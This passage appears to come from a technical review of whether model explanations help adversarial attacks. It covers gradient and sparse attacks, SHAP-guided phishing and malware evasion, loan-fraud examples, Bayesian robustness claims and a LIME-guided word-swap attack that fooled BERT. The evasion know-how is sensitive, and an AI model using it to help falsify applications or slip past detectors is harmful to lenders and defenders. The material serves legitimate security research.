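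$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, independently of the other features. The attacker therefore minimises each term separately by setting $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the margin falls by $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This is the FGSM step, applied to the margin instead of the loss. The attacker needs the sign of every slope but doesn't need to choose which features to change, since leaving feature $i$ unchanged gives up a reduction of $\epsilon|g_i|$. An importance score without a sign therefore doesn't help. Deng's score, for example, squares each slope, which removes its sign.

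Suppose the attacker has an $\ell_0$ budget of $k$ features and can move feature $i$ by at most $c_i$ in the harmful direction. Moving it that far lowers the margin by $|g_i|\,c_i$, so the best choice is the $k$ features with the largest products. The room for change, $c_i$, matters as much as the slope, $|g_i|$. If the debt entry has a slope of 3 but the credit bureau's records would expose any lie larger than 0.1 units, falsifying it lowers the margin by at most 0.3. Months in the job might have a slope of only 0.5 but room for a lie of 2 units, which would lower the margin by 1. Neither of the lender's charts includes the room for change.

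Choosing which features to change matters more when their products are more unequal. If 100 features all have the same product, changing any ten lowers the margin by the same amount. If ten of the 100 account for 90% of the total, changing those ten lowers the margin nine times as much as changing ten random features would on average.

This calculation ignores interactions between features, which matter for larger changes. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (0, 0), both slopes are zero and changing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, but raising both by 1 raises the output by 1. An attacker who ranked the features one at a time would miss the effect of changing them together.

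### Where attribution scores mislead

Attribution can miss the best feature to attack, even in a linear model. One example is $f(x_1, x_2) = 5x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0, 1), with a baseline of zero. Gradient times input gives the features scores of (0, 1), as do integrated gradients and Shapley values that count a missing feature as zero. These scores correctly explain the output of 1, since feature 1 is zero and adds nothing to it. But a one-unit change to feature 1 moves the output by 5, while the same change to feature 2 moves it by only 1, so an attacker who chose the feature with the higher score would get a fifth of the available effect.

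Many versions of SHAP use average feature values as the baseline $b$. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the score for feature $i$ is then $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. An applicant with exactly average debt gets a score of zero for debt, no matter how heavily the model weights debt. A limited-knowledge attacker who knows the averages can recover the weights by dividing each score by $x_i - b_i$, except for features whose values are average.

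This repair fails for more flexible models. For a model with one feature, integrated gradients gives a score of $f(x) - f(x')$, which depends only on the outputs at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Another's might rise from 0 to 2, then fall to 1 at the input. The feature scores 1 in both models, but raising it further increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

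Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks of reasonable size, no rule based on the scores alone can beat random guessing at whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. A score of zero also does not imply that the model is insensitive to the feature.

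The guarantee covers only the worst case, so the scores may still beat guessing on a particular model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across eight standard datasets. For very small changes, they recommend the plain gradient, which a white-box attacker already has. For larger changes, they recommend querying the model repeatedly, which a black-box attacker can do. Either attacker may therefore have a better guide than the published chart, unless the system limits queries.

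### When the effect of a change is uncertain

An attacker who does not know which model is in use may have only a range of estimates for each feature's effect. In an invented example, changing feature 1 by one unit lowers the margin by a normally distributed amount with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.8. For feature 2, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The attacker can change only one feature and gets one attempt.

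The attack succeeds if the fall is larger than the margin $m$. For a feature with mean effect $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability is

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Margin | Change feature 1 (uncertain effect) | Change feature 2 (reliable effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
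| 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | Almost 0 |

When the margin is 1.2, feature 2 is almost certain to overcome it, and feature 1's larger average effect doesn't make up for the risk that it falls short. When the margin is 2.5, feature 2 has almost no chance of overcoming it, while feature 1 might have a large enough effect in the deployed model. Attacking feature 1, the uncertain feature, is therefore better only for harder inputs, those with a margin above about 1.44.

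The budget also affects which feature to attack. In a linear model, doubling the allowed change doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so a margin of 2.5 becomes as easy to overcome as a margin of 1.25 was before. Feature 2 is then the better choice again, succeeding with probability 0.89 against 0.66. Because the better choice depends on both the input and the budget, "attack the uncertain features" cannot be right as a general rule.

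An attacker who knows the exact model doesn't need these estimates. If changing feature 1 lowers the deployed model's margin by 0.5 and changing feature 2 lowers it by 1.5, feature 2 is the better one to change, no matter how much feature 1's effect varies across other models the lender might have trained.

The spread also has no effect on the decision if the target is a large ensemble that averages its members' margins. Changing feature 1 lowers the average by 2, and changing feature 2 lowers it by 1.5. If the average margin starts at 1.2, both changes succeed. At 1.8 only the change to feature 1 succeeds, and at 2.5 neither does. With two classes and normally distributed margins, averaging probabilities instead of margins leads to the same decisions, although disagreement among the members brings the average probability closer to 50%.

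The spread in this example is closest to attribution uncertainty, but the published scores do not quite measure that spread. Deng's scores have no sign and are the same for every applicant. Chau's scores are specific to one applicant, but they measure a feature's contribution, which was zero in the linear example above for the feature with a weight of 5. The lender's second chart is even less similar to the spread, because it does not show how far the margin would fall.

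### Models that are unsure away from their data

Changing an uncertain feature can also move an input to a region where the model has little training data, and the model may then become less confident. Gal and Smith (2018) based a theorem on this effect in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. The theorem applies to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. Under its definition, adversarial examples are limited to confident errors. Either the model confidently classifies an input far from the training data, or a small change to an input moves the model from one confident prediction to another.

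A network has no such examples if it meets two conditions:

1. It classifies every training input correctly with full certainty, along with every variation that leaves the true label the same, such as a shifted copy of a photograph.
2. Its epistemic uncertainty is high everywhere except in a small ball around each of these inputs. If "confident" means a probability above 90%, high means more than 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90% prediction.

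In the proof, the balls can be small enough that the prediction stays confident and correct throughout each one, because the network's output is continuous. Outside the balls, the epistemic part of the entropy exceeds 0.47 bits, so the total does too. The probability must then lie between 10% and 90%, which is not confident. In a network like this, an attacker who wants a confident error should avoid any change that raises epistemic uncertainty.

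The result depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming that the network is never confidently wrong. Gal and Smith point out that they do not prove such a network exists, and that in some architectures uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. A network can also meet the second condition by being unsure about nearly everything, including valid inputs, which is why the first condition includes variations of the training data. The protection also depends on what the system does with unsure predictions. For example, a lender that approves every application with a predicted repayment probability above 50% would still approve a false one that scored 55%.

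Real networks can be confident about inputs far from their training data. Gal and Smith compared Monte Carlo dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard for small Bayesian networks. They mapped images of handwritten digits onto a plane to see how uncertainty varied. With dropout, the map had "holes", places far from any training image where the network was confident, but with HMC it did not. An attacker can find holes without gradients by laying a grid over the plane, measuring the network's uncertainty at each point, and turning the confident points farthest from the training data back into images. In a small test, this produced garbage images that the network classified confidently more often than a gradient attack did. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of the holes.

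A hole is a place where uncertainty is wrongly low, so an uncertainty attribution there would have little or no uncertainty to divide among the features. To find a hole, an attacker needs the model's uncertainty and some idea of where the training data lie. A system that returns an uncertainty figure with each prediction already supplies the uncertainty, even without an attribution chart.

Later evidence suggests that the second condition fails badly in practice. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) mixed clean and attacked images in equal parts and had each network reject its most uncertain cases first. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases as the network rejected more. Rejecting at random would give 50%. When the PGD images were made only to cause errors, three approximate methods, including dropout, scored between 25% and 39% on handwritten digits. They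 did worse than random because the networks were often more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. HMC scored 63% on the digits, which somewhat supports the idea that better inference helps, but only 48% on images of clothing.

### Gradients that cancel out

A second theoretical argument for the safety of Bayesian networks is that averaging over networks can cancel the gradients an attacker would follow. Suppose that a loan form asks for income twice, as a monthly and an annual figure, and that the two standardised entries $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every past customer. Network A predicts $2x_1 - x_2$ and network B predicts $-x_1 + 2x_2$. They agree on every past customer, so the data cannot show which is better. If a fraudster raises $x_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $x_2$ by 0.1, A's output rises by 0.3 and B's falls by 0.3, so their average does not change.

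Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, presented a general theorem of this kind. Real data usually occupy a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, called the data manifold. In the income example it is the line $x_1 = x_2$. The argument then has three steps:

- A network with enough parameters and unlimited training data has zero loss everywhere on the manifold, so the loss has no slope along it.
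- The data do not constrain the slope in directions that leave the manifold, and a single network can be very steep there.
- For every network with a given slope off the manifold, another fits the data equally well and has the opposite slope. If the prior (the distribution over weights before training) favours neither, both get the same weight and their slopes cancel.

Under these assumptions, the average gradient of the loss is zero at almost every point on the manifold, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

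The third step needed more support, because the existence of an opposite network does not guarantee that all the slopes cancel. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier cancellation as a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks when the data lie in a flat subspace. They also note that the average slope vanishes but the variance of the slopes generally does not, so each network drawn from the distribution can still be easy to attack.

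In the income example, each entry's slope averages 0.5 across the two networks, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both entries would look unremarkable on a chart of average importance. The spread would show that a single network might depend on them heavily, and the negative covariance between the slopes would suggest changing the entries in opposite directions. Here, attribution uncertainty contains information that average importance lacks, and an attacker could use it against a single deployed network. But without the weights, the attacker would have to guess which entry to raise and which to lower, or try both options.

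An importance map of a single network may also partly show where that network is vulnerable, though less obviously. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) argue that steep slopes off the data manifold give features an "apparent relevance" in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps, and that gradient attacks exploit the same slopes. In the idealised limit, averaging the maps over a Bayesian neural network removes this false relevance and leaves the features that matter for real data.

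The theorem offers finite networks much less protection than it seems to. It covers points on the manifold, but PGD starts from a random point that is almost always off it. FGSM ignores the gradient's size, so an average gradient that is tiny but not zero still produces a full-sized step, as Carbone and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can compute the exact distribution over a large network's weights, either.

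Carbone and colleagues seemed to confirm the theory when they reported that a network trained with HMC kept 97% accuracy on handwritten digits under PGD. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the code, including a step that converted scores into probabilities twice and numerical overflow that set many gradients to zero. After they fixed these errors and used 40 attack steps instead of 15, accuracy was 2.19%. They do not dispute the mathematics of the infinite limit. In their own tests on the same kind of data, HMC networks kept 0.57% accuracy and ordinary networks 1.10%, so the Bayesian treatment gave no visible benefit.

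Another problem was that the original attack averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and its gradient is $-\nabla p / p$. A network that has already fallen to $p = 0.01$ therefore gets 90 times the weight of one that is still at $p = 0.9$, so networks that the attack has already fooled dominate the average. It is better to average the probabilities first and then take the gradient of the loss, which gives every network the same weight. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019) had raised a related objection, attributing the apparent robustness of another Bayesian defence to an attack that ignored the randomness of the gradients.

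Bortolussi and colleagues report that Bayesian networks also resisted an attack that estimates gradients from queries. But a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety because a better one may exist, while a successful attack within the budget refutes a claim of robustness. A white-box attacker should expect gradients to work against the Bayesian networks that people can train today.

### Explanations that list what must change

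The closest theoretical link between explanations and attacks uses explanations that list conditions instead of scores. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees a certain prediction, whatever values the other features take. It defines a counterexample as a smallest set that guarantees a different prediction.

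Every explanation provably conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature. If some pair did not conflict, a single input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different predictions.

Their example is a model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. It has two explanations for "wait":

- The restaurant has some patrons, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes.
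- It is a weekend, the prices are below the top band, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes.

There are three counterexamples:

- The estimated wait is over 60 minutes.
- It is not a weekend, and the number of patrons is anything other than "some".
- The number of patrons is anything other than "some", and the prices are in the top band.

Someone with the complete list of explanations can find every counterexample by identifying the smallest consistent sets of values that conflict with every explanation. The counterexample closest to a given input yields the closest adversarial example. For example, if the input is an expensive restaurant on a weekday with some patrons and a ten-minute wait, changing either the number of patrons or the waiting time is enough to change the prediction.

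*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes these explanations, which apply to all inputs at once, from local ones, which concern one input and list features instead of values. A local "abductive" explanation is a smallest set of features whose current values fix the prediction. A "contrastive" explanation is a smallest set of features that can change the prediction while the others stay fixed. Each contrastive explanation contains at least one feature from every abductive explanation, and vice versa. In one example, features 1 and 4 together fix the prediction, and letting either one vary is enough to change it.

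*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that the features changed by an adversarial example form a set that can change the prediction, and that the size of this set is the example's $\ell_0$ distance. The smallest such set, which is the smallest contrastive explanation, therefore lists the features to change in the sparsest possible attack. It does not include the new values, but a black-box attacker who knows which two of 100 features to alter has far fewer combinations to try.

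Two other papers add a limit on how far the features may move. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines an abductive explanation as a smallest set of features that, when held fixed, rules out adversarial examples within a given distance. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) notes that a contrastive explanation within a given distance exists only if an adversarial example does. A system that returned such a contrastive explanation would reveal that an attack is possible and which features it needs.

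These results don't apply to SHAP, integrated gradients or the lender's charts, which have no such guarantees. The logical explanations are also hard to compute. Each check in the algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues is NP-hard, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their demonstration used networks that distinguish only two digits in black-and-white images, and it varied only a small patch of pixels in each image. A white-box attacker with enough computing power to produce these explanations could use the same solver to search for an attack directly.

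An attacker may also learn little from a single explanation. For an image of a 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, the algorithm found 20 explanations of one pixel each, so any one of those pixels was enough to keep the prediction at 5. The only counterexample had to conflict with all 20 explanations, and it changed the prediction to 6 by turning the whole patch white. An attacker who saw one explanation would know one pixel that had to be white but would still have to find the other 19.

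## Experiments in which feature importance chooses what to change

An attack guided by importance scores can succeed even if the scores didn't help. Suppose a fraudster falsifies the two entries on a loan application that the lender's explanation ranks as most important, and gets the loan. Falsifying two random entries might have worked just as well, and an attacker with access to the model's gradients might have needed to change only one. To test whether the explanation helped, an experiment has to compare the importance ranking with a random ranking or, for a white-box attacker, with the plain gradient, using the same perturbation budget.

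Few experiments use feature importance to choose what to change. The clearest comparison with random changes comes from a malware study. Most comparisons with gradient attacks use a weak gradient attack or give the two attacks different budgets.

### Sparse attacks that need no explanation

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, already ranked features by their gradients. If $F_j(x)$ is the network's output for class $j$ and the attacker wants class $t$, feature $i$ gets the score

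$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

provided that increasing the feature raises the output for class $t$ and lowers the total for the other classes. Otherwise the score is zero. The attack computes the scores again after each pair of pixels it changes. According to Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, it changed only around 4% of the input. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, that is about 31 pixels.

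If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to one, so when the probability of class $t$ rises, the others fall by the same total amount. The score is then the square of the slope of $F_t$. Deng's importance score is also a squared slope, but averaged over a dataset. A white-box attacker can therefore compute a similar score for the input under attack, and Deng's average adds little to it.

Newer sparse attacks search for the positions and sizes of the changes together. *SegPAR* (2026) describes one called sPGD, which writes the perturbation as

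$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here $p$ holds a proposed change for every feature, $m$ is a mask with ones at $k$ features and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. A mask of ones and zeros has no useful gradient, so sPGD keeps a continuous score for each feature, updates the scores by gradient, and puts the ones at the $k$ features with the highest scores. It updates $p$ with two gradients, one restricted to the features the mask selects and one that ignores the mask. The unrestricted gradient also improves the proposed changes to features that the mask may select later.

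*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites σ-zero (2025), another gradient method for the $\ell_0$ norm. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation, and its method can limit changes to single values, whole pixels or groups of pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports a budget of 120 pixels for training on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs with 1,024 pixels each.

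These attacks can revise their choice of features while they run, whereas a published importance chart describes only the original input. To show that the chart helps a white-box attacker who can change only a few features, an experiment would have to compare an attack guided by the chart with a method such as sPGD or σ-zero, with both changing the same number of features. None of the experiments below on importance-guided attacks includes that comparison.

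### A ranking without gradients

A feature ranking is more useful to an attacker who cannot compute gradients. In *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*, Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) assumed a limited-knowledge attacker who knows which features a model uses and their average values. Their attack, FIGA, has three parameters: the number of features to change ($n$), the amount of change ($\epsilon$) and the method that ranks the features.

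FIGA first scales every feature to run from 0 to 1. It then moves each of the top $n$ features by

$$\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_k x_k$$

Each chosen feature moves up if the class that the attacker wants to imitate has the higher average, and down if it has the lower one. A feature that would leave its range stops at 0 or 1. For an input whose scaled features add up to 6, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 with six chosen features moves each by a quarter of its range. An $\epsilon$ of 4 with 21 chosen features would move each by 1.14, more than the whole range, so they all end up at the highest or lowest value in the training data.

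The main dataset had 138,473 phishing pages and 210,266 legitimate ones, with 52 features taken from their addresses and source code. Gressel and colleagues also used three published phishing datasets and one census income dataset. They attacked six models on each dataset and reported the best result from a search over all three parameters, which covered 13,000 combinations per model on the main dataset. An attacker who could not test against the target would have to guess the settings, so these rates are upper limits for FIGA.

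The success rate is the share of the model's original detections that the attack removes. These are the results for the main dataset, with a last column for attacks on working web pages:

| Model | Features changed | $\epsilon$ | Success on feature values | Success on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 0.246 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 7 | 0.57 | 100% | 12.7% |
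| FastAI neural network | 49 | 0.491 | 100% | 21.1% |
| XGBoost | 20 | 4.0 | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| Decision tree | 25 | 4.0 | 98.7% | 24.0% |
| Random forest | 21 | 4.0 | 96.2% | 10.7% |

The second and third columns give the settings for the attack on feature values. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 94% for this attack, but the best settings in the results tables average more than 99% across the five datasets.

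Attacks on the three tree-based models needed far larger changes than attacks on the others. Against the decision tree, for example, they reached a 90% success rate only with $\epsilon$ above 3. On the census data, however, the best setting for the random forest had an $\epsilon$ of 0.736, compared with 1.144 for logistic regression.

Gressel and colleagues conclude that the ranking method matters much less than the number of features and the size of the change. They tried five methods, none of which was a random ranking. All did equally well against the models not based on trees, while two did somewhat better than the rest against the tree-based models.

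The comparison made a tie between the rankings likely because it used each method's highest success rate over all values of $n$ and $\epsilon$. When $n$ is 52, FIGA changes every feature, so all rankings produce the same attack. The models not based on trees were also easy to fool at every $n$, even with one feature. A ranking could therefore be very useful when $n$ is small and still tie with the others.

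FIGA also doesn't depend on the target's explanations. Two of its ranking methods, information gain and Gini impurity, measure how well a feature separates the classes in a dataset, so someone with similar data could compute them without seeing the lender's chart.

### From feature values to real pages and files

A model takes a list of numbers as input, but an attacker usually has to change the object that the numbers describe. When Gressel and colleagues turned their perturbations into working phishing pages, they only added material that visitors would not see, which left eight features they could increase freely. They generated 10,000 pages and extracted the features again, because a change meant for one feature often affects others. They then ran the models on the extracted features.

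Average success fell to 13.05%. The paper's introduction gives 52%, but the results table supports the lower figure. For four of the six models, the best attack changed all eight available features, so the importance ranking did not affect which features were changed. Gressel and colleagues expect that cleverer engineering would improve the result, and argue that even a 13% success rate would attract people who build phishing sites in bulk.

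If a loan application asks for income, debt and the ratio between them, a fraudster who lies about income must also change the ratio to match. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) found that only one earlier attack on tabular data supported such relations between features.

Malware detectors provide better evidence that an explanation can pick good features. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks*, represented each Android app by 76,889 yes-or-no features. They scored each feature by multiplying two numbers:

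- the range of its SHAP values across all apps, which measures how much the feature can move the prediction;
- the number of apps for which its SHAP value is above average, which measures how many apps it pushes towards "malicious".

They then chose the 75 features with the highest scores among those they could change without breaking the app. As a baseline, they chose 75 features that were common in one class and rare in the other. A detector built with LightGBM, a tree-based method, caught 97% of the original malware. It caught 77% after the baseline changes and 14% after the changes based on SHAP.

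Both attacks changed the same number of features, so the difference probably comes from the choice of features. But the SHAP calculation took about six hours, compared with ten seconds for the statistics, and it required full knowledge of one detector. Sun and colleagues left out gradient attacks because malware features cannot take arbitrary small changes. That is a good reason not to use a standard gradient attack, but gradients could still have ranked the features. One of the four detectors was a linear model, whose gradients are simply its weights.

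The exact ranking may again have mattered less than it seems. SAGE, another explanation method, scores features by how much they contribute to a model's accuracy. Only 26 of its top 75 features were also in the SHAP-based set, yet changing either set left the LightGBM detector catching fewer than 15% of the samples. Many different sets of 75 features may work, but not all do, since those chosen by simple statistics gave poor results.

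Sun and colleagues also rebuilt the modified apps and submitted them to 60 commercial antivirus engines. On average, 33.7 engines flagged the original malware, 27.4 flagged the versions based on statistics, and 23.3 flagged those based on SHAP. The paper's introduction reports that the attack bypassed an average of 36.69 engines, but this count includes about 26 that had also missed the original malware. The SHAP versions therefore evaded about ten additional engines, about four more than the versions based on statistics.

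The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) describes a different attack, on Windows malware. Researchers used SHAP to find the regions of each file that most influenced MalConv, a neural network that detects malware. On a dataset of 6,000 samples, changes in those regions evaded detection significantly more often than random changes. MalConv's gradients could also have ranked the regions, but the survey reports no comparison with them.

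### Importance scores against gradients

Mollard and colleagues directly compared two white-box attacks on images, FGSM and an attack guided by SHAP values. Unlike FGSM, the SHAP attack changes only pixels that have strong SHAP scores and very high or low pixel values, and it changes pixels with stronger scores more. The paper describes moving pixels that support the correct class towards a neutral value and pixels that oppose it towards the extremes, but the printed formula moves both kinds towards the neutral value.

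These are the shares of images that each attack caused the model to misclassify:

| Dataset | SHAP attack | FGSM | Size of FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 73% | 52% | 0.2 |
| Cats and dogs | 89% | 98% | 0.01 |
| Handwritten digits | 60% | 34% | 0.2 |
| Human faces | 98% | 69% | 0.2 |

The SHAP attack did better on three of the four datasets, but it is hard to say whether the budgets were equal. Mollard and colleagues adjusted the strength of each attack by eye, so that people would barely notice the changes, and didn't measure both attacks with a common norm. The FGSM steps of 0.2 are also more than six times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

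The baseline was probably weak as well. The paper attributes its version of FGSM to Kurakin and colleagues and elsewhere describes their method as iterative, so it is unclear whether the experiment used one step or several. The experiment included no comparison with PGD from several random starts, with AutoAttack or with any sparse attack.

FGSM also discards the size of each slope, so some of the SHAP attack's advantage may come from changing influential pixels more. An $\ell_2$ gradient attack also changes them more, without using SHAP values, so a fair test would compare it with the SHAP attack under the same $\ell_2$ budget.

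Mollard and colleagues offer another reason for their results. Gradients sometimes become uninformative when a model is very confident, and FGSM can then increase the model's confidence in the right answer. A white-box attacker can often avoid this weakness of attacks on the loss by using the gradient of the decision margin, because the margin doesn't flatten out in the same way as the probabilities.

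In *MISLEAD*, Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) also report outperforming gradient attacks, but on a much smaller problem. Their method uses SHAP values from many inputs to work out whether each feature should be high, medium or low to produce a given class. It then changes the features accordingly and uses a binary search to find the smallest change that works. The method needs access only to the model's predictions.

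They compared MISLEAD with PGD and a single-step gradient method on one model, a support vector machine that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. With changes limited to 0.2 on features scaled from 0 to 1, MISLEAD succeeded on 53% of the flowers and PGD on 52%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 100% and 79%. But ranking features by importance is of little use when there are only four to choose from, and a change of 0.4 is 40% of a measurement's range.

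When the attacks aimed for one particular species, the single-step method beat PGD at every limit, for example 58% to 22% at a limit of 0.2. PGD should usually do at least as well as a single step, so these results also suggest that it was run with poor settings. Khazanchi and colleagues also attacked four models on a larger set of bank-marketing records, but reported no gradient or random baseline for that test.

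Another way to test an explanation is to add it to an existing attack. *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) starts from the perturbation that a standard attack produces. It then uses an explanation to remove changes to features that already count against the correct class and add changes to features that support it. Amich and Eshete tested the method with seven attacks, four white-box and three black-box. The average increase in success was 28.78% for a network that classifies handwritten digits, 6.23% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and 5.41% for a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data.

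This design comes closer to measuring what an explanation adds to gradients, since several of the original attacks already use gradients. However, an average over seven attacks can rise because the weakest ones improve, so it doesn't show how much the explanation adds to the strongest. The booster also queries the model to check which changes work. Trying the same number of changes in random order might produce some of the same gain, and the average increases don't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of these queries.

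*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) found a similar benefit, with guidance from explanations lowering the models' accuracy under attack by a further 13.4% on average. Almost every attack succeeded on one malware dataset, where the features were binary and a single change could flip each feature that supported the correct answer. The explanations sometimes chose the wrong features, which the paper attributes to the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP.

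### Attackers who see only outputs and explanations

*Cutpurse* (2026) studies how explanations help people copy a model. It cites earlier work showing that importance scores also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs to fool a model.

In *XSUB*, Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024) assume a black-box attacker who also receives explanations. The attacker first searches images of another class for the one with the highest SHAP score on any pixel, then replaces the most important pixels of the image under attack with those of the other image. The attack uses a constant number of queries per image, and the attacker can run the search in advance.

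Vu and colleagues fooled a CIFAR-10 model 10.3% of the time by swapping a single pixel. Amplifying the swap up to a hundredfold raised the success rate to 79.6%. Their formula does not bring the result back into the valid range of pixel values, and an ordinary image file cannot store a value that far outside it. The higher rate therefore seems to apply to someone who can feed numbers directly into the model. Someone uploading a photograph would succeed closer to 10.3% of the time.

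Changing 90 pixels, with some values tripled, raised the attack's success rate to 96%. Ninety pixels is within the 120-pixel budget common in sparse training. However, no test changed 90 random pixels by the same amounts, and changes that large could be quite effective whichever pixels are chosen.

Vu and colleagues report that their attack beats EG-Booster, to which they attribute a success rate of 28.87%. They cite the earlier paper for this figure and don't describe running EG-Booster themselves. The figure is suspiciously close to 28.78%, the average increase that Amich and Eshete report on handwritten digits. If that is the source, the figure is a different measure on a different dataset. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the pixel swap is better.

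In text, an attacker can use an explanation to decide which word to replace. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, used LIME to find the most influential words in a sentence and replaced them with synonyms. They made 12 variants of one negative sentence about a company's finances, each with one word changed. Eleven fooled BERT, a widely used language model, but only four fooled a related model called Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. The test was very small and did not compare these changes with replacing randomly chosen words.

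The variants can also be valid without being convincing. One changed "poor stability" to "short stability", which BERT classified as positive. A human reader would probably still take it as negative, but might notice the awkward English.

### Leaving the important features alone

An analyst who reviews loan applications is likely to check income and debt most carefully. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore recommend the opposite strategy: change the features that people consider unimportant. For an input $x$, a desired outcome $t$ and a perturbation $r$, their attack minimises

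$$L(x + r, t) + \lambda\,\lVert v \odot r \rVert$$

The first term is the model's loss for the outcome the attacker wants. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes changes to features with high importance $v$. Ballet and colleagues use the correlation between each feature and the outcome as a stand-in for what an expert would check.

They tested the attack on neural networks trained on four sets of credit and loan records, with 250 test cases in each. They compared it with DeepFool, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change across the decision boundary:

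| Dataset | Success, new attack | Success, DeepFool | Average change, new attack | Average change, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94% | 100% | 0.344 | 0.210 |
| Credit-card default | 86% | 99.6% | 0.061 | 0.023 |
| Australian credit | 97% | 100% | 0.710 | 0.500 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.107 |

Avoiding important features made the attack somewhat less successful and its changes 1.7 times larger on average. After weighting each change by the feature's importance, however, the new attack's changes were 20% to 60% smaller than DeepFool's. The attacker therefore makes larger changes, but to entries that the analyst is less likely to check.

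This white-box attack still uses the gradient to find the direction of each change, and uses importance scores only to decide which entries to change less. A published importance chart could help an attacker in the same way if analysts used it to decide which entries to verify. The attacker would then look for entries with low importance scores but large gradients, and the chart shows only the scores.

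Gressel and colleagues explicitly disagree with the recommendation to change only the less important features. The two recommendations make sense in different settings. In their phishing experiments, the changes were invisible on the page, so there was little reason to avoid the features that affected the model most. A loan analyst reads the entries, so a lie in an important one is more likely to be noticed. In the earlier calculation, the attacker wants the largest product of slope and room for change, and importance can raise the slope while reducing the room.

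*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) treats changing less important features as one of several ways to hide an attack. Others are to protect features that cannot plausibly change or to limit the cost of the changes. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* notes that nobody had compared these approaches or tested them on human reviewers. The smaller weighted changes reported by Ballet and colleagues therefore show that the attack avoids features correlated with the outcome, but no analyst has yet tried to spot the false applications.

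## Experiments in which uncertainty steers the attack

A fraudster who trusted the lender's second chart would falsify months in the current job, because that entry contributes most to the model's uncertainty. A direct test of this strategy would change the features that an uncertainty attribution method, such as Watson's or Wang's, scores highest, and compare the results with the same random and gradient baselines used to test importance scores. In all the attacks below, the attackers instead compute the model's uncertainty themselves and use it, without an attribution method, to choose either a region of the input or a direction of change.

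### Changing only the uncertain regions

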